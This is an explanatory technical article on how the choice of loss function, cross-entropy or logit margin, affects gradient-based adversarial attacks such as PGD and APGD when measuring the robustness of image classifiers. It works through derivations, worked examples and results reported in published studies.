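# High-loss inputs that are not adversarial: how the choice of objective affects gradient-based attacks

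## How gradient-based attacks search for adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier mislabel the image. Researchers use such attacks mostly to test models. They limit the size of the change, attack every image in a test set and count how many the model still classifies correctly. Testers with full access to the model usually use gradient-based attacks. These attacks compute how each pixel affects a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and then adjust the pixels to raise it. The final count therefore depends partly on the model and partly on which loss the attack raises and how well it does so.

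### From pixels to a loss

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an image $x$ and computes one raw score for each class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax makes every value positive and makes them add up to 1, and it keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The cross-entropy (CE) loss for an image whose true class is $y$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of that class:

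$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a three-class model gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The CE loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. The loss approaches 0 as the true class's probability approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Raising the CE loss is therefore the same as lowering the true class's probability.

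Training lowers this loss by changing the model's weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image.

### The attacker's goal and its stand-in

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the goal formally. For an image $x$ that the model correctly assigns to class $y$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ with valid pixel values such that

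$$\arg\max_{k} z_k(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$$

$\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The most common way to measure the change is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, unless the attack is targeted, meaning that it pushes the image towards one chosen class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that some papers do not require the model to have classified the original image correctly. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

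The natural quantity for an attacker to maximise is the classification error, or 0-1 error, which is 0 when the prediction is right and 1 when it is wrong. A tiny change to one pixel of a correctly classified image almost always leaves the predicted class the same, so the error stays at exactly 0 and its gradient is zero. The error changes only at the decision boundary, where the top two classes tie, and there it jumps from 0 to 1 and has no gradient. A gradient-based attack therefore gets no direction from it, even when the image is very close to the boundary.

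Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, start their analysis from this discontinuity. The standard response to it is to maximise something else, a smooth function $L$ of the logits and the true class:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(z(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$$

The function $L$ is the attack objective, also called a surrogate loss. Cross-entropy (CE) is the usual choice. The main alternatives are margin losses, which compare the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes.

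### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for this maximisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for robustness tests. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(x^{t}, y) \right) \right)$$

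The attack first computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The sign function then keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. This suits an $\ell_\infty$ budget because the budget limits each pixel value separately, so moving a pixel with little influence doesn't reduce how far a more influential one can move.

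The last operation, $\Pi$, is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that was 100 in the original image must end between 92 and 108. If it is now 107 and the attack adds a step of 2, the projection brings it back from 109 to 108. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven steps in one direction would move a pixel value 14 away from the original, so the projection is often active. Despite the "descent" in its name, PGD in this setting ascends the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss.

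The loss surface has many local peaks, and the peak an attack reaches depends on where it starts. PGD therefore usually begins at a random point inside the budget instead of at the original image, and testers with enough computing power repeat the search from several random points. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a general form of the algorithm that checks the model's prediction after every step and can stop as soon as the prediction is wrong. This stopping rule uses the 0-1 error, which cannot guide the search itself.

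Restarts can find adversarial examples that extra steps miss. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy for their model under a single 40-step run. A single 100-step run lowered accuracy to 91.8%, and twenty 40-step runs lowered it to 90.4%. The gap is wider for a CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, whereas an outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, got it down to 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Mosbach used 1,000 test images, so sampling error could explain a point or two of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

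### How APGD sets its step size

Plain PGD keeps the step size $\alpha$ fixed, and its results depend heavily on that value. Croce and Hein tried a range of fixed step sizes and found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but extremely small steps, which did no better in the end. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), requires the tester to choose only the number of iterations.

APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range, so that early moves can cross the whole region. It then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on; in a run of 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint it halves the step size in either of two cases:

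- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best value found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest objective value it has seen. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous move as momentum. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, with every attack maximizing the CE loss. On 32 of the models, APGD gave a lower accuracy than the best of the six. When the objective is CE, though, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss, whatever class the model assigns to it.

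### Why a weak attack flatters the model

The standard summary of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true one because every successful attack produces an actual adversarial example, but the attack may miss examples that a better search would find.

An attack that falls short of the worst case always underestimates the model's risk, whereas the average loss on a random test set may be too high or too low, and these errors cancel over many test sets. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the difference between a model's true worst-case risk and the risk measured with an attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This difference can be very large. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10,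 kept 75% accuracy in the kind of evaluation its designers had used, but less than 10% when Uesato and colleagues applied a stronger attack.

Well-built models show smaller gaps of the same sort. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model that had 87.3% accuracy on unmodified images. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein later tested a CIFAR-10 model from the same work using AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, and found a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%.

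Many of the models in these tests were adversarially trained. At each training step the developer attacks the current model and updates its weights on the perturbed images, so that training minimises the highest loss an attack can find instead of the loss on clean images. The training attack is normally a short PGD run on the CE loss, and evaluators often test the finished model with a longer run of the same attack. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains with ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and tests with twenty. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the training attack alone, because a model can become resistant to that attack in particular. Ye and colleagues also report results for other attacks. Their larger network, with ordinary PGD training, has a robust accuracy of 55.21% under PGD, 54.49% under APGD on the CE loss and 51.84% under AutoAttack. Better step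 sizes on the same objective account for less than one point of the drop, and the rest appears only when the evaluation adds attacks that do not use CE.

### How cross-entropy became the objective

CE entered the field as part of an argument about linearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear model with weights $w$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes its output by $w^{\top}\eta$, and if no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest increase comes from $\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. The increase grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that deep networks behave almost linearly too, and put the gradient of a cost function $J$ in the place of the weights:

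$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) \right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. It uses the network's training cost as $J$, because backpropagation computes the gradient of that cost efficiently. The method needed to be fast, partly so that it could generate adversarial examples during training. It worked well on the undefended networks of the time. One MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the images FGSM produced with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

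In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) wrote $J$ as the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid X)$. They repeated the step many times with a small step size, clipping the image back into the budget after each step. This "basic iterative method" is PGD without the random start. They stated that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the one-step method with small budgets cut the model's accuracy by only about half.

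Mądry and colleagues ran the iterated attack, PGD, from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different peaks with nearly the same CE loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, which would make PGD a "universal" attack of its kind. In their one comparison with a margin loss on CIFAR-10, 30 steps on that loss left the model at 46.8% accuracy, against 45.8% for 20 steps on CE, so the comparison gave no reason to switch from CE. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) still describe PGD and its variants, such as APGD, as almost the universal benchmark for robustness.

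The evidence from 100,000 starting points concerns the height of the loss, however, whereas robust accuracy depends on how many predictions are wrong. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the CE loss at every PGD step for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and found similar average loss curves for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. Averages over thousands of images cannot show whether an attack that raises the CE loss of a particular image as far as the budget allows also makes the model choose a wrong class. The usual checks on an attack don't settle this either. For example, doubling the number of steps, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, reveals a search that stopped too early but leaves the objective unchanged.

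## Why a higher cross-entropy loss need not mean a wrong prediction

A model predicts the class with the highest probability, but the CE loss depends only on the probability of the true class. An attack can therefore greatly reduce the true class's probability and still fail, because no single wrong class has gained enough to overtake it. Liu and colleagues use the term "high-loss non-adversarial example" for a perturbed input that the model still classifies correctly, although its CE loss is higher than that of a successful adversarial example for the same original image.

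The definition compares losses, so no particular loss value identifies such an input. A tester who runs only PGD can't recognise one, because that requires a second attack that succeeds on the same image with a lower loss.

### A ten-class case

In *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues first published the example they still use to introduce the problem. It comes from comparing PGD with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares logits instead of using cross-entropy. The original is a CIFAR-10 image whose true class is 4, and both perturbed versions stay within the 8/255 budget.

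| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | 1.438 | 2.864 |
| Logit of class 6 | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of class 6 | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 49.5% | 7.8% |
| CE loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Predicted class | 4 (correct) | 6 (wrong) |

The failed attack has a higher CE loss than the successful one because it left the true class with less probability. However, almost half of the total probability went to eight classes that were never close to being the predicted class, the largest of which has 9.83%. In the successful attack, class 6 has nearly all of the probability that the true class lost.

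The gradient of CE with respect to the logits shows how an attack can end up in this position:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

A step that raises CE pushes the true class's logit down and each wrong class's logit up in proportion to that wrong class's current probability. In the failed input, class 6 holds 29% of the probability outside the true class, so it gets 29% of the upward push and the other eight wrong classes get the rest. In the successful input, its share is 88%. As one wrong class becomes more probable relative to the others, its share of the push grows, which probably helps explain why CE works on most images. CE can fail when a perturbation can raise the logits of several wrong classes together more easily than it can raise one of them far enough to change the prediction.

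*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) addresses the same weakness in attacks that have access only to a model's outputs. It uses the term "class drift" for the problem with losses that depend only on the true class, because such a loss does not direct the attack toward one particular wrong class.

For six images, Liu and colleagues also sampled random perturbations within the budget, projected them onto a plane and plotted both the true class's probability and the gap between that probability and the highest wrong-class probability. The two quantities were lowest in the same region for three of the images but in different regions for the other three. On those three, an attack that minimises the true class's probability misses the region where the gap is lowest. The plots illustrate the mechanism well but are weak evidence about real attacks, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values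 and two dimensions fitted to random perturbations capture very little of that space.

Lowering the true class's logit and raising the top rival's logit each change the whole set of probabilities. In the same work, Liu and colleagues calculate that, with more than two classes, these two changes point in related but different directions, with a cosine similarity strictly between 0 and 1. For the failed input in the table, their formula gives about 0.51, an angle of roughly 59 degrees. The calculation assumes each logit can be adjusted freely, whereas an attack can only change pixels, and doing so moves all the logits at once.

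### Which loss values settle the outcome

If the model misclassifies an input, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the true class. These two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the true class has probability at most 1/2, and the CE loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A loss below $\ln 2$ therefore guarantees a correct prediction, which *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) also proves.

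Suppose the model classifies the input correctly. No class has more probability than the true one, and the $K$ probabilities add up to 1, so the true class has at least $1/K$. The CE loss is therefore at most $\ln K$, and any higher loss guarantees a wrong prediction.

When the true-class probability $p$ is between $1/K$ and $1/2$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the cross-entropy (CE) loss does not determine whether the prediction is correct. The loss is $-\ln p$ however the remaining $1-p$ is distributed. If it is spread evenly over the other classes, each of them has less than $p$ and the prediction is correct. If one wrong class has all of it, that class has more than $p$ and the prediction is wrong.

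| Number of classes | Loss range in which both outcomes are possible | Corresponding true-class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 only (a tie) | 50% |
| 10 | 0.693 to 2.303 | 50% to 10% |
| 100 | 0.693 to 4.605 | 50% to 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.693 to 6.908 | 50% to 0.1% |

With two classes the range shrinks to a single point, so the problem cannot occur. It needs at least three classes, and the range widens as their number grows. A correctly classified input reaches the upper limit only if all $K$ classes tie, which is a very unusual output for a trained model with a thousand classes. These limits only describe what is possible, so how often attacks end on high-loss inputs that are still correctly classified has to be measured.

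Inside the range, the attack succeeds if the top rival's share of the remaining probability exceeds $p/(1-p)$. In the failed case above, the true class had 30.25%, so class 6 needed more than 43% of the remainder and had only 29%. The successful attack left the true class with more probability, which raised the requirement to 53%, but class 6 had 88% of the remainder. Lowering $p$ makes the requirement easier to meet, so CE is still useful as an objective, but it doesn't measure whether any rival meets the requirement.

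Liu and colleagues conclude from their example that a high cross-entropy loss does not guarantee that an input is adversarial. This stops being true once the loss is high enough. On CIFAR-10, every input with a loss above 2.303 is misclassified.

The limits also narrow down the images on which an attack can fail because it uses CE. A perfect search would always find the highest CE loss within the budget. If that loss is above $\ln K$, the attack has succeeded. If it is below $\ln 2$, no adversarial example exists for that image, because any such example would have a higher loss. A perfect search on CE can miss an adversarial example only when the highest loss lies between these two values. Real attacks may stop at a lower peak, so a failed run that ends below $\ln 2$ does not prove that the image has no adversarial example.

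### How cross-entropy relates to the logit margin

The logit margin is a more direct measure of success. It is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

$$m = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$$

The logit margin is negative when the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) evaluates loss functions by comparing their values on correct and wrong outputs. For the logit margin, these two sets of values meet only at 0, but for cross-entropy with $K$ classes, they overlap from $\ln 2$ to $\ln K$.

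To connect the two quantities, divide the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by $e^{z_y}$. This gives

$$\mathrm{CE} = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\right)$$

The sum has $K-1$ positive terms, and the largest of them is $e^m$. The whole sum is therefore at least $e^m$ and at most $(K-1)e^m$, so

$$\ln(1 + e^m) \;\leq\; \mathrm{CE} \;\leq\; \ln\left(1 + (K-1)e^m\right)$$

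At the decision boundary, where $m = 0$, the two bounds are again $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$. CE is close to the lower bound when one rival accounts for most of the sum and close to the upper bound when all the rivals have nearly equal logits. The failed input has a margin of −0.402, so its loss could be anywhere between 0.512 and 1.949, and its value of 1.196 is well inside that range. The successful input has a margin of 0.503 and a lower bound of 0.976. Its loss is only slightly higher, at 1.057, because class 6 accounts for nearly the whole sum.

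The inequality also bounds the margin when only the loss is known. If a ten-class model gives an input a CE loss of 1.196, the margin could be anywhere from about −1.36 to 0.84.

It follows too that CE can rank two inputs in the wrong order only if their margins are fairly close. Let the first input have the higher CE and the second the higher margin. The sum for the first input is at most $(K-1)e^{m_1}$, the sum for the second is at least $e^{m_2}$, and the first sum is the larger one. Hence

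$$m_2 - m_1 < \ln(K-1)$$

The limit is 2.197 for ten classes, and the two inputs in the table differ by 0.905. The limit is 6.907 for a thousand classes. For two classes it is 0, so a wrong order is impossible. The sum then has only one term, so CE equals $\ln(1+e^m)$, and any perturbation that maximises CE also maximises the margin.

### A linear model with three classes

The CIFAR-10 case compares the end points of two imperfect searches, so it doesn't show whether the true maximum of CE within the budget would have been adversarial. Robey and colleagues built an example small enough to solve exactly, and in it the input that maximizes CE within the budget is not adversarial.

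The model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and gives its three classes the logits

$$z = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1)$$

The input is $(0, -1)$, which gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The perturbation $(\eta_1, \eta_2)$ can have an $\ell_2$ norm (straight-line length) of at most 0.8, so the permitted perturbations fill a disc of that radius. Increasing $\eta_2$ lowers the true class's logit and leaves the other two logits unchanged. Changing $\eta_1$ raises one of those two and lowers the other by the same amount.

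After the perturbation the CE loss is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \ln\left(1 + \left(e^{\eta_1} + e^{-\eta_1}\right) e^{\eta_2 - 1}\right)$$

Robey and colleagues locate its maximum with the help of a plot, but a derivative settles the matter. More upward movement always raises the loss, so the best perturbation lies on the upper edge of the disc, where $\eta_2 = \sqrt{0.64 - \eta_1^2}$. Along this edge the logarithm of the product inside the brackets changes with $\eta_1$ at the rate

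$$\tanh \eta_1 - \frac{\eta_1}{\sqrt{0.64 - \eta_1^2}}$$

For positive $\eta_1$, the first term is smaller than $\eta_1$ and the second is larger, so the rate is negative and the loss falls. The example is symmetric, so the loss also falls as $\eta_1$ moves below zero. The maximum is therefore at $(0, 0.8)$, straight up.

| Perturbation | Logits | CE loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.551 | correct |
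| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.970 | correct |
| (0.566, 0.566) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.920 | wrong |

The diagonal perturbation uses the same budget and changes the prediction to the third class, yet its loss is lower because the sum inside the CE formula is smaller. At $(0, 0.8)$, both rivals trail the true class by 0.2, and each contributes $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$ to the sum, for a total of 1.64. On the diagonal, one rival leads by 0.13 and contributes 1.14, while the other trails by 1.0 and contributes 0.37, for a total of 1.51.

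For every budget between $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.707) and 1, adversarial examples exist, but the CE maximum is not one of them. A diagonal move of length $1/\sqrt{2}$ makes the true class tie with a rival, so a slightly longer one makes the prediction wrong. By the same derivative argument, the CE maximum is straight up for every budget below 1, and the prediction there is still correct.

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy could still find a wrong prediction by chance. With a budget of 0.8, the model is wrong in two regions that make up about 5% of the disc. A run from a random starting point may cross one of them on its way to the maximum loss, and a tester who checks the prediction after every step would record a success. A run from the original input misses both regions, because the sideways effects on the two rival classes cancel and the gradient points straight up.

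Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, describe another three-class example, in which the logits are the three input values 3, 2 and 1. Changing the first two values by −0.501 and 0.5 changes the prediction to the second class. They tried every perturbation on a grid of 800 × 800 × 800 points, keeping those of length at most 0.7078 with no value changed by more than 0.51. They then ranked the perturbations by CE and by an alternative loss, and found that far more of the alternative's top-ranked perturbations changed the prediction. Within their limits, the highest CE is about 0.807, at logits of roughly 2.49, 2.48 and 1.12, where the prediction is still narrowly the first class. The perturbation described above, which does change the prediction, has a lower CE of 0.799. This example is more fragile than the previous one, because the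 shortest perturbation that produces even a tie has length 0.7071 and almost any increase in the budget would help the CE attack.

### Why an upper bound suits the defender and not the attacker

Robey and colleagues trace these failures to a mismatch between training and attacking. A developer minimises a loss that is an upper bound on the 0-1 error, meaning that it is never smaller than the error. If the average loss on a set of images is 0.1, the model gets at most 10% of them wrong, and lowering the loss lowers this limit. An attacker maximises the loss, but raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error. The attacker needs to maximise a lower bound on the error, or a quantity whose sign determines whether the prediction is wrong, such as the logit margin.

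The inequality can fail when the loss is CE with natural logarithms. The misclassified input in the linear example has an error of 1 and a CE loss of 0.920, so the loss is not an upper bound on the error. Dividing CE by $\ln 2$ fixes this, because every misclassified input has a CE loss of at least $\ln 2$. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states the corresponding condition for two classes, that the loss must be at least 1 at the decision boundary. The division makes no difference to an attacker, because it keeps the perturbations in the same order of loss.

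With $K$ classes, a correctly classified input never has a cross-entropy loss above $\ln K$. On CIFAR-10 this limit is 2.303, whatever the perturbation budget or the quality of the model. Robey and colleagues write that the maximised loss can be "arbitrarily large" while the prediction stays correct, and Robey (2024) repeats the wording in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. This is true for upper bounds in general, but false for cross-entropy with a fixed number of classes.

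Their own illustration is consistent with the ceiling. It compares two possible outputs for an input whose true class is the first:

$$z_A = \left(\tfrac{1}{K} + \epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{K} - \epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{K}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{K}\right), \qquad z_B = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,\; 0, \dots, 0\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, not the perturbation budget. Robey and colleagues call the vectors logits but treat the entries as probabilities. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, output A is correct and has a loss of 2.21, while output B is wrong and has a loss of 0.71. An attacker who maximises CE would therefore choose A. The loss of A grows without limit only if the number of classes does too. With two classes the attacker would choose B, so the example needs at least three.

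The upper-bound argument shows that an upper bound by itself gives an attacker no guarantee, but it doesn't explain why maximising CE fails. CE divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the error for two classes or ten, yet with two classes maximising it always finds an adversarial example if one exists. The failures come from the sum over several wrong classes, which can grow while each of them still scores below the true class. Robey and colleagues remove the sum by maximising the margin for each wrong class separately, which is the basis of their BETA attack.

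Mianjy and Arora instead maximise a lower bound on the 0-1 error. For two classes, let $u$ be the true class's logit minus the other one. They replace the CE loss, $\ln(1+e^{-u})$, with its reflection, $-\ln(1+e^{u})$, which never exceeds the 0-1 error. Both losses decrease as $u$ rises, so they rank perturbations identically, and a perfect search would do equally well with either. In practice, on an ordinarily trained network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 produced an error rate of 0.3% with CE and 25.6% with the reflected loss. The gap must therefore come from the search, most plausibly from CE gradients that almost vanish when the model is confident.

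## How often it happens, and how it is measured

Liu and colleagues counted high-loss non-adversarial examples on six CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, all trained with standard adversarial training. Their reference attacks were Carlini-Wagner, FAB and Jitter. For each image on which PGD failed and the reference attack succeeded, they took the CE loss of PGD's failed input and subtracted the CE loss of the successful one. They report results for three of the models and describe the other three as consistent. Each table cell gives the number of images and the mean difference in CE.

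| Model | Carlini-Wagner | FAB | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 190; 0.105 | 213; 0.201 | 173; 0.107 |
| GoogLeNet | 192; 0.097 | 212; 0.182 | 180; 0.106 |
| VGG-19 | 202; 0.111 | 215; 0.202 | 192; 0.113 |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so these counts are 1.7% to 2.2% of it. Liu and colleagues report an incidence of 1.5% to 3% across their settings.

Only images with a positive difference fit the definition, and the mean is not enough to work out how many there are. If half of the 190 images in the first cell had a difference of 0.30 and the other half had −0.09, the mean would still be 0.105, but only 95 images would fit the definition. Strictly, the stated incidence is the rate at which PGD fails on an image that another attack can get misclassified. The positive means show that some of these images are high-loss non-adversarial examples, and probably many are.

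The size of the difference also depends on the reference attack. Croce and Hein (2020) designed FAB to find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction (*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*). Whenever FAB reaches a misclassified input, it moves back towards the original image. It ends with a short search for the decision boundary on the line between the original image and the misclassified input. Its results therefore lie almost on the boundary, where CE is usually lower than deeper inside the wrong class. This probably explains why the mean difference is nearly twice as large for FAB as for Carlini-Wagner.

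*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) introduces Jitter, which also favours small perturbations: once the prediction is wrong, it divides its objective by the size of the perturbation. A tester could enlarge the measured difference without changing PGD, just by moving each successful input back towards the decision boundary.

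### Images that only one attack can break

Liu and colleagues also compared which CIFAR-10 images PGD and Carlini-Wagner succeed on, using an adversarially trained ResNet-34 and 500 steps per attack. Both attacks succeeded on the same 54.71% of images. Only Carlini-Wagner succeeded on a further 1.57%, and only PGD succeeded on another 1.84%. Robust accuracy is therefore 43.45% against PGD alone, and 41.88% if an attack on an image counts as successful when either method succeeds.

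The success rates appear to include images that the model misclassified before any attack, since the same work's ImageNet results list rates of 21% to 49% with no attack. Counting these images raises the shared 54.71% but should hardly affect the two exclusive groups, because the images normally stay misclassified under both attacks.

A perfect search on the logit margin would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. Carlini-Wagner missed 184 images (1.84%) on which PGD succeeded, so those misses must come from its search. PGD's 157 misses (1.57%) could also come from its search rather than from its objective.

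### How the gap depends on the defence

The near tie between the two attacks disappears on models trained with other methods. Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-34 models trained with plain adversarial training and with three later variants, MART, HAT and LOAT. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | PGD | APGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
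|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.55 | 57.28 | 56.28 | 58.70 |
| MART | 48.47 | 49.37 | 53.70 | 55.10 |
| HAT | 46.91 | 47.66 | 50.63 | 53.24 |
| LOAT | 45.10 | 45.96 | 49.28 | 51.39 |

On the MART model, Carlini-Wagner breaks 5.23 percentage points more images than PGD. This means that at least 523 of the 10,000 images are broken by Carlini-Wagner but not by PGD, and the number is higher if PGD breaks any that Carlini-Wagner doesn't. The stated incidence of 1.5% to 3% comes from models with plain adversarial training and is too low for the MART model.

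MART's advantage in robust accuracy over plain adversarial training also depends on the attack. It is 8.1 points under PGD, 2.6 under Carlini-Wagner and 3.6 under AutoAttack, so more than half of the advantage measured with PGD disappears under AutoAttack. APGD, which also maximizes cross-entropy by default, recovers only 0.9 points of the 5.23-point gap, so a better step-size rule is not enough to close it. Overfitting to the training attack can't fully explain the gap either, because all four methods train against the same ten-step PGD attack and plain adversarial training shows no gap.

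With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, the order reverses. PGD succeeds on 60.42% of images for the MART model and Carlini-Wagner on 48.60%, most likely because this version of Carlini-Wagner searches poorly. On the plain adversarially trained model, Carlini-Wagner's success rate stays at about 94.7% when the budget rises from 2.5 to 3.0, whereas PGD reaches 99.99%. PGD's lead does not show that CE is a good objective under $\ell_2$, since Liu and colleagues' own attack, SDM, succeeds on 68.02% of images for the same MART model.

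Adding classes widens the range of losses in which CE can be misleading, but it does not reliably widen the gap. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, PGD beat Carlini-Wagner on five of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested.

PGD and Carlini-Wagner differ in more than their objectives, so a comparison that changes only the loss is better evidence of the objective's effect. Schwinn and colleagues ran APGD with several losses on 19 CIFAR-10 models. The logit margin loss gave lower robust accuracy than CE on 15 models, and CE gave lower accuracy on four. Some models have unusual logits or gradients that make them hard to test for other reasons. Excluding these leaves 15 models. The margin loss gave lower accuracy on 12 of them, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and CE did on three, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. The 3.6-point gap is for a model by Wang and colleagues, who developed MART.

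Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study ran the same comparison on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with CE and 49.46% with the logit margin. Some of those models have gradients that are nearly useless to an attacker, which probably inflates the average gap. On models trained for $\ell_2$ robustness, the losses differed only slightly, so the margin objective is unlikely to explain Carlini-Wagner's weaker results there. Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally well on most models.

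### A wrong objective or an incomplete search

PGD can miss an adversarial example for two reasons. The input with the highest CE loss within the budget may be correctly classified, in which case CE is the wrong objective for that image. Or that input may be misclassified but PGD did not reach it, in which case the search was incomplete.

A higher CE at PGD's failed input does not show which of the two happened. On the images that SDM broke and PGD did not, the overlap study found a mean CE of 1.19 for PGD's inputs and 1.03 for SDM's. The loss could have maxima well above 1.19, and some of those may be adversarial.

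The sign of the difference for each image is more informative than the mean difference over a group. If PGD's failed input has a lower CE than a known adversarial example, PGD did not find the highest loss, so its search was incomplete. If the failed input has a higher CE, both explanations remain possible. Publishing the share of images with each sign would therefore reveal some of the search failures without requiring a new attack.

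The overlap study gives a rough idea of how much a better search can recover. SDM succeeds on 2.24% of images that PGD misses, and APGD succeeds on 0.73%. The reported success rates imply that SDM also breaks the images that APGD gains. APGD therefore breaks about a third of the images that SDM gains over PGD, using ten runs of 50 steps instead of PGD's single run of 500. The other two thirds may need a different objective, or only an even better search.

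A tester could start a new CE ascent from the adversarial example that the other attack found, with steps small enough to follow the loss surface. If the ascent ends at a misclassified input with a higher CE than PGD's failed one, the original search was incomplete. If it crosses the decision boundary and ends at a correct prediction, the CE gradient leads away from the adversarial region, and the objective is at fault, at least locally. If it ends at a misclassified input with a lower CE than the failed one, the objective ranks the failed attack's peak above this adversarial one, although a higher adversarial peak could exist elsewhere.

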